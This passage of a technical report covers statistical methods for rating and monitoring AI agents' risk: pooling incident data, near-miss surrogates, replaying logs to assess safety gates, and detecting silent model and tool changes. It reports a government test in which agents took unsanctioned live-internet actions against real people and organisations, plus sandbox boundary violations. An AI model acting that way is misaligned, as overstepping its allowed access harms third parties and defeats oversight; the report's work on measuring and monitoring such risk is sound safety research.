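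Dependence matters most when harm requires several steps to succeed. Suppose each of two steps succeeds 1% of the time. Both succeed in 0.01% of cases if they are independent, but in 1% of cases if one hidden cause, such as a weakness in the model, decides both. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of example to show why a limit on average success rates isn't enough.

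They also show that what testers can conclude from a test in which the agent never succeeds depends on how much progress it loses after a failure. In their example, testers try each of four steps of a dangerous task ten times, and every attempt fails. If a failure sends the agent back to the start, testers can conclude with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they can conclude this for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that success rates in deployment never exceed those in the test, which the test cannot check.

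### Pooling evidence across agents

A company can make more of one agent's short record by combining it with the records of similar agents. Suppose that it adds an eleventh agent to the high band, and that this agent completes 10,000 runs. Bayesian pooling starts from a prior, which is an estimate made before the new data. Here the prior is the band's rate of 6 per 100,000, and the company decides how many runs it should count for. The updated estimate is

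(prior incidents + new incidents) ÷ (prior runs + new runs)

With a weight of 50,000 runs, the prior counts as 3 incidents. If the agent has no incidents, the estimate falls to 3 ÷ 60,000, or 5.0 per 100,000. If it has two, the estimate rises to 5 ÷ 60,000, or 8.3 per 100,000, far below the 20 per 100,000 in the agent's own record. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the chosen weight.

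| Weight of the prior (invented data) | Estimate after no incidents | Estimate after two incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 runs | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| 50,000 runs | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| 500,000 runs | 5.9 | 6.3 |

How much weight to give a band's record depends on how much its agents differ. The record should count heavily if they are nearly identical, but for little if one has a dangerous tool that the others lack. Engineers and medical statisticians face the same choice. *Coating Breakdown Prediction for Ships and Inspection Planning* (2026) pools compartments with few recorded defects and lets the analyst set the degree of pooling. *Monitoring Adverse Events Through Bayesian Nonparametric Clustering Across Studies* (2025) groups similar patients and combines their counts of side effects with their exposure. Six incidents among ten agents are too few to estimate how much the agents differ, so the fleet's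 owner would have to choose the weight largely by judgement.

When there are no incidents, the estimated risk can depend heavily on the prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new medical contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. They then used a prior based on the old agent, which caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and assumed a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. This lowered the upper bound to 0.11%. Both calculations use the same 167 patients, so the sixteenfold difference comes from the prior.

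Even supposedly neutral priors affect the estimate. For an agent with 10,000 runs and no incidents, the commonly used uniform and Jeffreys priors give estimated incident rates of 10 and 5 per 100,000 runs. Before any runs are observed, both priors assign a 50% chance to an incident rate above one in two, which is implausible for an agent fit to deploy. An assessor should therefore publish the prior and show the result under at least one reasonable alternative.

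### Asking experts and scoring their answers

If no similar agents exist, the prior has to come from experts. Winkler and colleagues found it fairly easy to ask an expert for an average rate and a value that the true rate is 95% likely to be below, and to fit a distribution to the two answers.

"The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems" recommends that experts give their best estimates instead of cautious ones. Co-author James Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. Using the rule-of-three upper bound on the false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%. Using the paper's best estimate of that rate, it was 5.3%, so the cautious figure had understated the danger to her.

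Expert estimates of the same risk can differ widely. Insurers of early nuclear plants expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the period estimated one in 20,000. There had been too few accidents at the time to show which estimate was better. According to Trout and colleagues, a later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude.

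A company can learn sooner which experts to trust by also asking them about quantities it will soon know, such as next month's number of blocked tool calls. If an expert gives a 90% range for each of ten such quantities, about nine of the ranges should contain the true value. A well-calibrated expert would get five or fewer right in only about one of every 600 sets of ten. Among experts who pass this test, those who give narrower ranges are more useful.

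A company can score forecasts of incident counts by the probability they gave to the count that occurred. Suppose one expert expected 5 incidents in the high band, another expected 1, and 6 occurred. That count has a probability of 14.6% under the first forecast and 0.05% under the second. If the company trusted both experts equally beforehand, it should now favour the first by 286 to 1. This again assumes that incidents are independent. If one faulty update caused all 6, the evidence for the first expert is much weaker.

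### Near misses, red-team results and sandbox violations

Since incidents are rare, an index could be tested against a surrogate outcome, an event that is easier to observe. Suppose the company logs every time an agent crosses a boundary set for it, and one crossing in ten harms someone. The fleet's 15 incidents would come with 135 near misses, making 150 crossings, with 30 in the low band and 60 in each of the other two. From the lowest band to the highest, the 95% intervals for crossings per 100,000 runs would be 3.4–7.1, 15–26 and 46–77, so all three bands would be clearly distinct after a single year.

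This works because of an assumption in the example:

incidents per run = crossings per run × share of crossings that cause harm

If the share of crossings that cause harm is the same in every band, the bands' crossing rates have the same ratios as their incident rates. Confirming only the order of the bands requires just that the share not fall as scores rise. But when the share differs between bands, the surrogate can mislead. Suppose low-band agents cross a boundary 50 times per 100,000 runs but have read-only access, so 1 crossing in 100 causes harm. High-band agents cross one only 30 times per 100,000 runs, but they have write access, and 1 crossing in 5 causes harm. Their incident rates are 0.5 and 6 per 100,000 runs, the same as in the fleet, yet in a test against crossings the index would appear to rank the bands backwards.

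Near misses therefore test ratings for autonomy or attack surface better than they test ratings for blast radius, because blast radius largely determines whether a crossing does harm. The company also needs some real incidents to check the share in each band, and must repeat the check when permissions change.

Red teams, testers who attack a system on purpose, measure how often attacks succeed, but the incident rate also depends on how often attackers try. Suppose an agent that reads outside email resists 95% of attacks and is attacked once in every 10,000 runs, while an internal agent resists 50% and is attacked once in every 10 million runs. The email agent would have 100 times as many successful attacks per run, even though a red team would find that each attack on it is one-tenth as likely to succeed. Red-team results are more useful for comparing agents that face the same attackers and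 have the same access.

The number of violations in a sandbox depends on which hazards its designers include. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) ran 16 models through matching versions of the same test world. The models wrote across a forbidden boundary in 0.5% of runs in the ordinary version and in 24.5% of runs in the version with a hazard designed to induce such writes. Estimating the rate in deployment from these figures requires knowing how often real tasks contain such a hazard.

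A surrogate can also measure the wrong ability. Tang and colleagues tested models from 2023 to 2025 on 328 risky situations in three ways. When asked whether a described action was risky, the models answered correctly more than 98% of the time. When shown a record of an agent taking the action, they recognised the risk in 78% of cases on average. When they had to act in the same situation, they behaved safely only 13% of the time on average, and the best model did so 26% of the time. An index validated against the first test would be useless because every model passes it. Results on the third test also depend on the prompt. Claude 3 did better than DeepSeek-R1 with a plain prompt (25.6% against 15.6%), but R1 did better when the prompt included safety instructions (69.2% against 50.0%).

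### What 10 runs out of 122 can establish

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that these actions caused no real-world harm, so they count as near misses under the definition used for the fleet.

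The figure of 8.2% (10 out of 122) is not the rate at which deployed agents do such things. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It says the tested configurations are not commercially available. The task was also hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. These conditions probably made violations more likely, though some agents broke the rules even with correct instructions.

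The percentage also depends on which models AISI chose. Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%). The other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and there were none in the 44 runs with the remaining five models. Without Mythos 5, the overall share would have been 1.3%.

The runs were also not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online. The usual 95% interval for 10 out of 122 (about 4% to 14%) is therefore too narrow, even for a repeat of the same test.

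The tests show that the behaviour is possible, since one clear case is enough to establish that. AISI says that it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. Estimating that would require tests with ordinary tasks, normal safeguards and restricted internet access, and enough runs for finding no violations to be informative. If 3,000 independent runs under those conditions produced no violation, the upper bound on the violation rate would still be 1 in 1,000.

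### Whether to score agents before incident data exist

A company with 100 agents and time to examine ten must choose which ten now. Without an index, it will choose by reputation, recent news or whoever complains loudest. A written rule treats identical ratings the same way, and a critic can point to the rating or weight that seems wrong. Waiting for data may not help, because a low-risk group takes years to produce enough incidents and the agents will have changed by then. Trout and colleagues make this argument for insurance. They want insurers to use performance tests until claims records exist, since tests measure the current system and can distinguish between two agents built on the same model. They note that nuclear insurers have long varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering safety reports.

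The case is persuasive that a choice has to be made, but less persuasive that it will be made well. A rule can be applied consistently and still give wrong answers, and none of the agent indices described above comes with evidence that it identifies harmful agents better than an experienced reviewer does. The nuclear insurers' estimate looks impressive in hindsight, but the government's estimate, which was fifty times lower, was also carefully considered.

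Opponents of early scoring worry that a manager who reads "low" as "safe" may remove the approval step from low-scoring agents, so that the score helps cause the incidents it was meant to prevent. A figure such as 2.6 also looks the same whether it is based on a thousand incidents or on a discussion in a meeting. Kovrr's *What to Require Before Trusting an Agent Risk Figure* (2026) says that most failures specific to agents have no base rate (a known frequency to start from), so nobody can state their annual likelihood with confidence. Kovrr sells risk quantification, so it has an interest in the standard it sets, but its distinction between types of failure is useful. An assessor can take a rate for stolen credentials from conventional loss data, but for an attack that corrupts an agent's memory, the evidence supports only a range.

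This objection applies to most rankings as well as to stated frequencies, because most rankings rely on hidden assumptions about frequency. Defenders therefore usually can't avoid it by offering only a ranked list with the reasons for each position, which is what Kovrr asks for. Among the software release agent, accounts assistant and web research agent compared earlier, the release agent has the largest blast radius and the research agent has the largest attack surface. Deciding which of those two is riskier requires an assumption about how often attackers will exploit that surface. A ranking needs no such assumption only when one agent is at least as bad as another on every input, which isn't true of any pair among the three.

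How far to rely on an untested score should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If a company uses the score to decide which agents to review first, a wrong ranking wastes some reviews and delays others. The company can limit this harm by choosing two of its ten agents at random, which can also show whether low-scoring agents have problems that the index misses. To remove a safeguard or set an insurance premium, the company needs an incident rate as well as a ranking. It should give that rate as a range and state which parts rest on borrowed data or judgment.

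## Estimating the risk of a planned change to an agent

The firm with the accounts assistant may want to block risky tool calls, add a tool or move to a newer model. The changed agent has no record yet, so nobody can count its incidents. A live trial would produce a record, but it would also expose suppliers to the risk the firm is trying to measure. Zhao and colleagues instead treat the problem as statistical inference from logs of the current agent, which the firm already has, and work out what those logs can establish about a change before it goes live. The logs are enough to estimate the risk of some changes but not others, however much data the firm collects from the current agent.

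### Replay up to the first deviation

Suppose the harness currently runs every tool call, and a monitor scores each call from 0 to 1 before it runs. The firm plans to add a gate that acts on any call scoring above a threshold. A stopping gate ends the run at that call, while a retry gate blocks the call and lets the agent try something else.

To replay a logged run, an analyst applies the new rule to the recorded scores step by step, without running the agent. The logged run shows exactly what the changed agent would have done until the new rule first acts differently from the old one. This point is the first deviation, and there are three cases:

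- The new rule never acts differently. The logged outcome then holds for the changed agent too.
- The new rule stops the run. The log shows everything up to the stop, and the firm has to declare what follows. Zhao and colleagues count the task as failed, keep any harm already done and assume no later harm.
- The new rule refuses a call and the agent continues. The log has no evidence about the rest of the run, because the logged agent never received a refusal.

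The changed agent's harm rate is therefore

(harmful runs without a deviation + runs harmed before a stop + harmful runs that continue) ÷ all runs

and replay leaves only the runs that continue unresolved.

The declaration about stopped runs can greatly change the estimated harm rate. In one log of 1,000 sandbox runs, replaying a stopping gate gave a harm rate of 3.9%, with 372 runs stopped before any harm. If 16% of those stopped runs later led to harm, perhaps because an employee made a mistake finishing the job by hand, the rate would reach about 10%. Logs can't show whether this would happen, and the experiments did not test it.

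Replay works much better for stricter rules than for looser ones, because a log includes the steps that a stricter rule would cut off but not the steps that the existing rule's refusals prevented. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise firms to log under the most permissive rule that is safe. The new rule must also give the same answer every time it receives the same recorded input. A threshold meets this condition, but a clerk may decide the same case differently on different occasions, so the firm can't use replay to predict the effect of adding a clerk's approval.

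### Why a log must record when harm occurred

A stopping gate with a threshold of 0.94 would end the four-step run from the start of the report (scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30) before its third call. Suppose the log also shows that the run caused harm, but not at which step. The gate would have acted too late if the second call leaked a list of unpaid bills, but it would have prevented the leak if the fourth call was responsible. The log would be the same in both cases, and collecting more logs of this kind would not distinguish them.

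If a log doesn't record when harm occurred, a cautious analyst has to assume that it came before the new gate would have stopped the run. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of this assumption in a log of 300 runs. When the timing was known, 12 runs remained harmful under the gate, and the firm could certify with 95% confidence that the harm rate was at most 6.4%. Without the timing, the analyst had to count 37 runs as harmful, and the upper bound rose to 15.9%. In a log of 1,000 runs, the bound rose from 5.1% to 11.1%, and with a stronger agent it rose from 25.3% to 35.3%.

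Sometimes an analyst can recover the timing later. In a simulated airline booking system, the team reran its harm checker on the logged calls and recovered the timing in all 1,200 runs, because those calls alone determined the state of the database. This wouldn't work for a payments database that clerks also edit.

### Two assumptions behind replay

Replay assumes that nothing changes except what the firm has declared. Suppose the firm installs its gate in the same week that its supplier puts a different model behind the same product name. The logged runs then come from the old model, so replay will predict how that model would behave with the gate, even though the firm no longer uses it. Monitoring is needed to detect such undeclared changes.

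The other assumption is that the agent does not anticipate the change. Zhao and colleagues tested this by announcing the gate in the prompt. Across 400 matched sets of runs with the same tasks and random seeds, the gate stopped 153 runs without the announcement and 181 with it. Replay from logs without the announcement therefore underestimated the stop rate with it by about 7 percentage points. Ten of the 400 runs were harmful in each condition, so the announcement had no visible effect on harm. The experiment can't show whether the agent understood the announcement or merely reacted to different wording.

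A test also has to match the conditions the agent will start from. In another experiment, one agent worked on a task for up to seven steps, and a second agent then took over its files. The second agent broke the sandbox's rules in 11.5% of these relays. On the same tasks with a clean workspace, it broke them in 17.8% of runs. When it started from a saved copy of the first agent's files, it broke them in just under 12%.

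The two agents also tended to fail in the same relays. Both broke the rules in 8.5% of relays, about four times the 2% expected if they had failed independently. A company that connects two agents therefore can't calculate their joint risk from their separate scores.

### Bounds and reruns from saved states

When some runs continue past the point where the evidence ends, an analyst can still limit the risk to a range. The lower bound is the risk if none of these unresolved runs ends in harm, and the upper bound is the risk if all of them do. This is an example of partial identification, in which the data limit a quantity to a range rather than a single value.

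Suppose the firm wants to drop the clerk's approval of outgoing email. In 10,000 logged runs (an invented figure), the clerk approved every message in 9,800 runs, one of which caused harm, and rejected a message in the other 200, none of which caused harm. If the agent doesn't know about the change, dropping approval wouldn't alter the outcomes of the 9,800 runs, but any of the other 200 could become harmful, so the new total would be between 1 and 201 harmful runs. Staff could narrow this range by reading the rejected messages, since a message with a harmless typing error is unlikely to cause a serious loss.

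A retry gate is harder to assess because the log doesn't show what the agent does after a refusal. To find out, the firm reruns only the unresolved runs, or a random sample of them. For each one, it restores a saved copy of the agent's environment from just before the blocked call, refuses the call and lets the agent continue under the new rule.

The result is only as good as the restored copy. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), which trains agents by replaying decisions from restored tool states, likewise requires saved states that reproduce the environment exactly. Errors in restoration have a limited effect on the overall harm rate:

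largest error in the harm rate = share of runs that are unresolved × largest error in their harm probability

If this error is at least as large as the gap between the true harm rate and the highest acceptable rate, no number of reruns can establish that the change is safe. For example, if 20% of runs are unresolved, a restoration error of 10 percentage points in those runs produces an error of 2 points in the overall rate. If the true rate is 2 points below the limit, that error equals the gap.

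Saving every state would take a lot of storage, but the firm doesn't need them all to test threshold rules. The first call that a threshold rule blocks must have a higher score than every earlier call, so the firm only needs saved states for calls that meet this condition. In the four-step run, the fourth call scored 0.30, and any threshold low enough to block it would already have blocked the third, so the firm doesn't need a saved state for the fourth. In the largest experiment, saving only the necessary states would have reduced storage from 441 to 173 gigabytes.

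### A test of two retry rules

For that experiment, Zhao and colleagues logged 7,200 runs of an agent that ran commands through a bash shell. They counted a run as harmful if the agent executed a command that broke a written policy, for instance by using the network or deleting files outside its workspace. They then considered two retry rules, each allowing two retries. The lenient rule would have blocked at least one call in 14% of runs, and the strict rule in 41%.

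The team decided in advance to approve a retry rule only if the upper 95% confidence limit on the harm rate was at most 25% and the lower limit on the task success rate was at least 37%. The team also recorded its predictions before looking at the results of live runs.

| Harm rate | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| From the log alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| From the log and targeted reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
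| In live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision after reruns | Reject | Approve |
| Decision after live runs | Reject | Approve |

Both ranges in the first row include 25%, so the team could not decide on either rule from the log alone. For the strict rule, replay found no deviation in 4,271 runs, of which 387 were harmful. The rule would have blocked a call in the other 2,929 runs, and in about 334 of these the agent had already caused harm. These two groups of harmful runs give the lower limit of 10.0%. The upper limit also counts the other blocked runs as harmful, except 69 that were blocked at their last step and had done no harm by then. The reruns replaced this range with a count of 1,140 harmful runs in all, or 15.8%.

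Simpler methods would have misled the firm. Assuming that the agent stops after every refusal gives an estimated harm rate of about 24.5% under the lenient rule, just under the limit, but the live rate was 28.8%. This assumption also underestimates how often the agent completes its task after a refusal, so the firm would have rejected the strict rule. Ignoring the gates gives an estimated harm rate of 34.5% under both rules.

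The reruns took 31,706 calls to the agent's model. A live test large enough to reach both decisions in at least 90% of random samples would have taken about twice as many. The team calculated that test's size after seeing the results, so a firm planning one beforehand might choose a different size. The reruns also relied on an existing log, which had taken another 102,779 calls to collect. Together, the log and reruns took more than twice as many calls as the live test would have. Targeted reruns therefore make sense only for a firm whose agents produce suitable logs in ordinary use.

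In two smaller experiments, one with a weaker bash agent and one in the airline system, the predictions also matched live results within the margins set in advance. In all four comparisons, though, live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than predicted. These gaps are small, but underestimating harm is more dangerous than overestimating it when a firm is deciding whether to approve a change, so a firm close to its limit should add an allowance to the prediction.

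### Why old logs reveal little about a new model

A replacement model can deviate from a logged run at the first step. Zhao and colleagues gave a replacement model the logged inputs and random seeds from 99 runs, and it reproduced none of them. The original model reproduced all 99, which shows that the replay procedure worked. But the original model reproduced only two runs when the server used different numerical routines, and only one when the server used a different numerical precision.

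Exact reproduction is a strict standard, but an analyst needs it because any difference in wording, even in a harmless command, changes the input to later steps. The new model might still complete the task safely, but the analyst can't assume that it will. The log therefore gave no information about the new model's harm rate, and the team did not estimate it. A firm in this position needs to run the new model from the beginning of each task.

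A team planning a change to an agent can still reuse the tasks and contexts from its logs. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method in which researchers give a candidate model the contexts of real past conversations and count undesired behaviour in its responses. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI tested the method on four GPT-5-series models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their predictions before they could see usage data.

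*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time when a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is easier than predicting the rate itself. The method also has the advantage that models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in simulation as in real use. Outsiders may be able to use it too, since OpenAI found that predictions of real failure rates based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, were "surprisingly accurate".

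These results come from OpenAI's tests of its own models, and a reply in a conversation is much simpler than an agent's run. The accounts assistant's second step depends on what the mailbox search returned, so a new model that searches for something else needs a working mailbox to continue. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this by training a simulator on old logs and running the new agent inside it. The paper also explains that averaging the outcomes of old runs gives a severely biased estimate, because those runs are not a representative sample of what the new agent would do. A simulator avoids the need for saved states, but its predictions depend on how well it imitates tools and users.

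### What the bash sandbox leaves untested

Zhao and colleagues ran unusually careful experiments, but they defined harm as breaking a sandbox policy, as judged by an automatic checker. In the invented fleet's terms, these violations are near misses at most. They acknowledge that the checker may miss some disguised commands. The agents weren't trying to evade oversight, and all came from a single family of open-weight models, with 14 and 27 billion parameters. The experiments don't show how well replay would work for an agent that recognises and avoids a monitor, or for one under prompt injection attack.

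Restoring a sandbox is also easier than restoring a workplace. The team checked its saved states by comparing only files. In an earlier version of the procedure, restoration from later steps failed all ten checks. A firm can copy the assistant's workspace, but it can't return a supplier's inbox to its earlier state or withdraw a payment. The firm could rerun the assistant against copies of the mailbox and database, but the restoration error would be larger.

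The greatest difference between the main experiment and the fleet is how common harm is. Without a gate, the bash agent in the experiment caused harm in 34.5% of runs. At the fleet's average of 1.5 incidents per 100,000 runs, a log of 7,200 runs would probably contain none. Worst-case bounds also become far too wide. If a retry rule would block a call in 1% of runs and the log shows no harm, the upper bound is 1,000 incidents per 100,000 runs, more than 160 times the rate in the fleet's high band. So for rare incidents, a firm will usually have to apply these methods to a surrogate outcome such as a boundary crossing, with the limits described earlier.

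### Which changes call for a new score

A planned change to an agent may alter one of its ratings, in which case the firm should recalculate the score. It may also alter how often agents with a given score cause incidents, in which case the evidence that validated the index no longer applies. A new model can change the incident rate without changing any rating, as in the invented fleet when the supplier replaced the model behind every agent.

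The table applies the reasoning behind replay to common changes. The experiments covered stopping rules, retry rules, new models and connected agents. The rows on looser approval, permissions and tools extend the same reasoning to changes the experiments did not cover.

| Declared change | What the old log can establish | Action on the score | Action on the validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter stopping rule, not announced to the agent | The new harm rate, if the log has the timing of harm and the firm declares what follows a stop | Update the safeguard rating | Update the incident rate by replay |
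| Retry rule or narrower permission | Outcomes of runs that never trigger a refusal | Update the safeguard or permission rating | Use bounds, or rerun the other runs |
| Looser approval rule | Outcomes of runs in which the old rule never intervened | Update the autonomy rating | Examine or rerun the runs in which it intervened |
| New tool | Very little, because the tool's description changes the agent's input from the first step | Update the tool rating | Collect new runs |
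| New model | Very little, but its tasks are reusable | Recalculate, and record the model version with the score | Collect new runs |
| Connection to another agent | At best, a range for the joint risk | Score the agents together | Test them together |

The experiment with two retry rules also shows that safeguards need more than a yes-or-no rating. An index that records only whether an approval gate exists would give both rules the same credit, although in live runs the lenient rule reduced the share of harmful runs by 16% and the strict rule by 52%.

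Replay also limits how far a validated incident rate can move. If both assumptions hold and the new rule would act differently in a share d of runs, the rate can rise or fall by at most d. Suppose a band has a validated rate of 6 incidents per 100,000 runs. If the new rule affects 1 run in 100,000, the new rate must be between 5 and 7 per 100,000, and the old validation is still useful. If it affects 1% of runs, the limit is too wide to be useful. A stopping rule cannot raise the rate, provided that stopped runs cause no later harm, so the old rate remains a valid upper limit.

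A stopping rule could change the ranking of agents even though it would not raise any agent's incident rate. It may prevent most incidents for agents whose harmful calls the monitor scores accurately, but few for agents whose harmful calls look ordinary. The firm should therefore check the ranking by replaying the rule separately for each band, or for each agent if it has enough data.

### What to log before the change

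A firm has to decide what to record before it knows which changes it will want to make. The requirements below come from Zhao and colleagues and add to the fields an incident record needs.

| Field | Purpose | When a firm can omit it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's score at each step | Finds the first deviation | When rerunning the monitor gives identical scores, as it did for all 3,589 in one log |
| Harm at each step | Separates harm before a stop from harm after it | When a checker can work out the timing from the logged calls |
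| Cost at each step | Gives the cost up to a stop | When another field determines it |
| Agent's inputs, random seeds and server settings | Allows a rerun of the agent on the same decisions | When the change depends only on fields already in the log |
| Saved states before high-scoring calls | Allow targeted reruns | When the firm plans only stopping rules |

An ordinary audit log may lack several of these. Google's self-assessment includes a question about whether an agent keeps a clear record of its actions, inputs and outputs, and a firm could truthfully answer yes without having any monitor scores or saved states. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it has no general test for whether those records are sufficient to assess a particular change.

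Detailed logs and saved states can contain suppliers' and customers' data, so the firm also needs limits on who can read them and how long it keeps them. It can store less by keeping only the fields that a planned replay requires. Before anyone looks at the results, the firm should record its definition of an incident, its assumption about stopped runs, and the highest harm rate it will accept.

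## Detecting drift in running agents and their tools

A firm can assess a change before release only if it knows about it, but many changes affect a running agent without any decision by the firm. A provider may update the model, a vendor may edit a tool, or attackers may learn new methods. Any of these can change the incident rate associated with a risk score without changing the score.

### Seven kinds of drift

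The examples in the table are invented and use the accounts assistant.

| Kind of drift | Example | Index inputs that respond | Index inputs that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Clerks start asking the assistant to negotiate payment dates | An impact rating, if someone reviews it | Ratings of tools, permissions and safeguards |
| Changed link between score and harm | The firm turns off the model's step-by-step reasoning to save money | None | All |
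| Changed base rate | A new payments database holds more wrong dates, and errors rise by the same factor for every agent | None | All |
| Silent model update | The provider puts a different model behind the same name | None in AIVSS or AIRQ | All |
| Altered tool or permission | An administrator gives the database account write access | Ratings of tools and blast radius, after a new assessment | The ratings on file until then |
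| Accumulated memory | The assistant saves a false bank account number from an email and uses it months later | The AIVSS memory rating, when the firm first turns on long-term memory | The same rating, as the contents build up |
| New attackers | A criminal group starts sending invoices with hidden instructions | The AIVSS threat multiplier and AIRQ's penalties, once someone publishes the attack | Ratings of the agent's own design |

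If only the base rate changes, the ranking of agents stays the same and the company only has to adjust its predicted rates. But the ranking can reverse if the link changes, for example when the company turns off reasoning for some agents but not others.

The reasoning example has experimental support. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. An agent could therefore pass its tests with reasoning on and become riskier when its operator turns reasoning off. Kaplan caused the drift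 deliberately and tested chat answers rather than tool use, so the size of the effect in deployed agents is unknown.

### Models that change behind a fixed name

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine model providers disclose about changes to their models after release. All nine offer versioned model names, but only two publish which version each general name, or alias, currently stands for. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests is the one in the published safety tests. DeepSeek used the alias "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over nineteen months.

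*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) suggests how much a model's behaviour can change within two months. It compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025, both run through the API. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, and in October the ratio was about the reverse. The August results came from another project, SpiralBench, so differences in procedure could have contributed, but ChatGPT-4o gave similar results on both occasions.

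*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that results changed under the same dated version name, which should be more stable than an alias. One experiment with GPT-4o was run eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. The measured effect averaged 1.176 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. After checks of the protocol and the model name, the paper attributes the change to a silent model update. This is one case, and eight exact zeros could also come from an unnoticed fault in the test software.

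The company that hosts a model can also alter its behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of seven hosting companies disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Lower precision saves money but can change a model's answers. Another host, Replicate, labels each deployment with a fingerprint computed from its contents, so customers can check that they are still using the version they tested. Hosts that lack such a check therefore have little technical reason not to offer one.

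### Tools that change after approval

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which programs called servers offer tools to agents. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry and found that 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, the text or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. Many of those changes may be harmless rewording, but 4.2% of the servers moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, though neither the registry nor the agent can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

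The registry doesn't record versions of the tool definitions, which tell the agent what each tool does, so the true amount of change is probably higher. *ETDI* (2025) notes that the software connecting agents to tools typically doesn't check a definition again after a user has approved it.

Over a shorter period, the rate of change is lower. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of server records changed, and 3.3% changed their description. So a firm that uses ten typical servers should expect about one changed record a month.

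Bharti simulated rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most often in the past. This caught only about 20% of the already known servers whose descriptions changed next, and about half of all description changes occurred on servers that had just arrived. Bharti recommends checking a server whenever the fingerprint (hash) of its description changes, and checking the whole catalogue at regular intervals.

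### Version checks and probes

The simplest monitor is a program that compares the running system with a record of each agent's model version, system prompt, tools and permissions from when the agent was rated. For agents in the top risk tier, *Recursive Governance* recommends checking the hash of the system prompt on every run and asking the provider for the model version every hour. If the model has changed, the firm suspends the agent until it passes new tests. The version check catches only model changes that the provider reports.

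Hashes also miss changes in a tool's behaviour when its definition stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) store a tool's responses to a set of test inputs when it is approved, then repeat some of the inputs later and compare the responses, ignoring fields such as timestamps that always differ. They checked 59 tools on 16 real servers for eleven weeks. Seven gave different responses although their version numbers had not changed.

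In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced tools with altered copies. Probing reduced the number of tasks that received corrupted data from 15 of 16 to 9 of 16. The agent completed the same share of tasks with and without probing, so a firm monitoring only completion would not have noticed the corruption. Two altered tools passed every check because none of the stored inputs triggered their changed behaviour. Probing also can't detect a tool that returns correct answers while copying messages to a stranger. A firm can safely probe a lookup tool, but probing a payment tool would make payments unless the vendor offers a test mode.

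Similar methods exist for models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a hypothesis test for whether a model's parameters have changed, designed to need few queries. A positive result means that the model has changed, but the change may not make it riskier. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that deployers block an update until it passes their own safety tests, which they can do only if the provider lets them stay on the old version in the meantime.

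### Comparing behaviour before and after

A firm can also compare what the agent does. *RADE* (2026) defines a simple measure for a fixed set of test requests:

D = share of requests for which the two versions choose different outcomes

where an outcome is, for instance, to answer, refuse, ask a person or act. The measure shows which requests need inspection. It misses an assistant that still emails the supplier but now gives the wrong date. It also can't detect new tasks, because the test requests stay the same. For that, the firm has to compare live runs from two periods, for example by the mix of tools they call.

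Any comparison needs a null test, in which the firm measures the same version twice. Kaplan cites earlier tests of GPT models in which an unchanged version gave different answers to between 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions, so a D of 5% could be noise. Kaplan also recommends stating how large a change a test could have missed. If none of 300 independent test requests changed, up to 1% of all requests could still have changed, by the rule of three. Averaging over many topics can also hide a change. In Kaplan's experiments, an overall score missed drift concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour.

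The drift detector in *Recursive Governance* compares the reasoning that an agent writes before it acts:

1. A fixed language tool converts the reasoning in each of 500 approved runs into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its content.
2. The average of these embeddings becomes the baseline.
3. The detector averages the latest 100 live runs in the same way and measures the angle between the two averages. The drift score is one minus the cosine of that angle.
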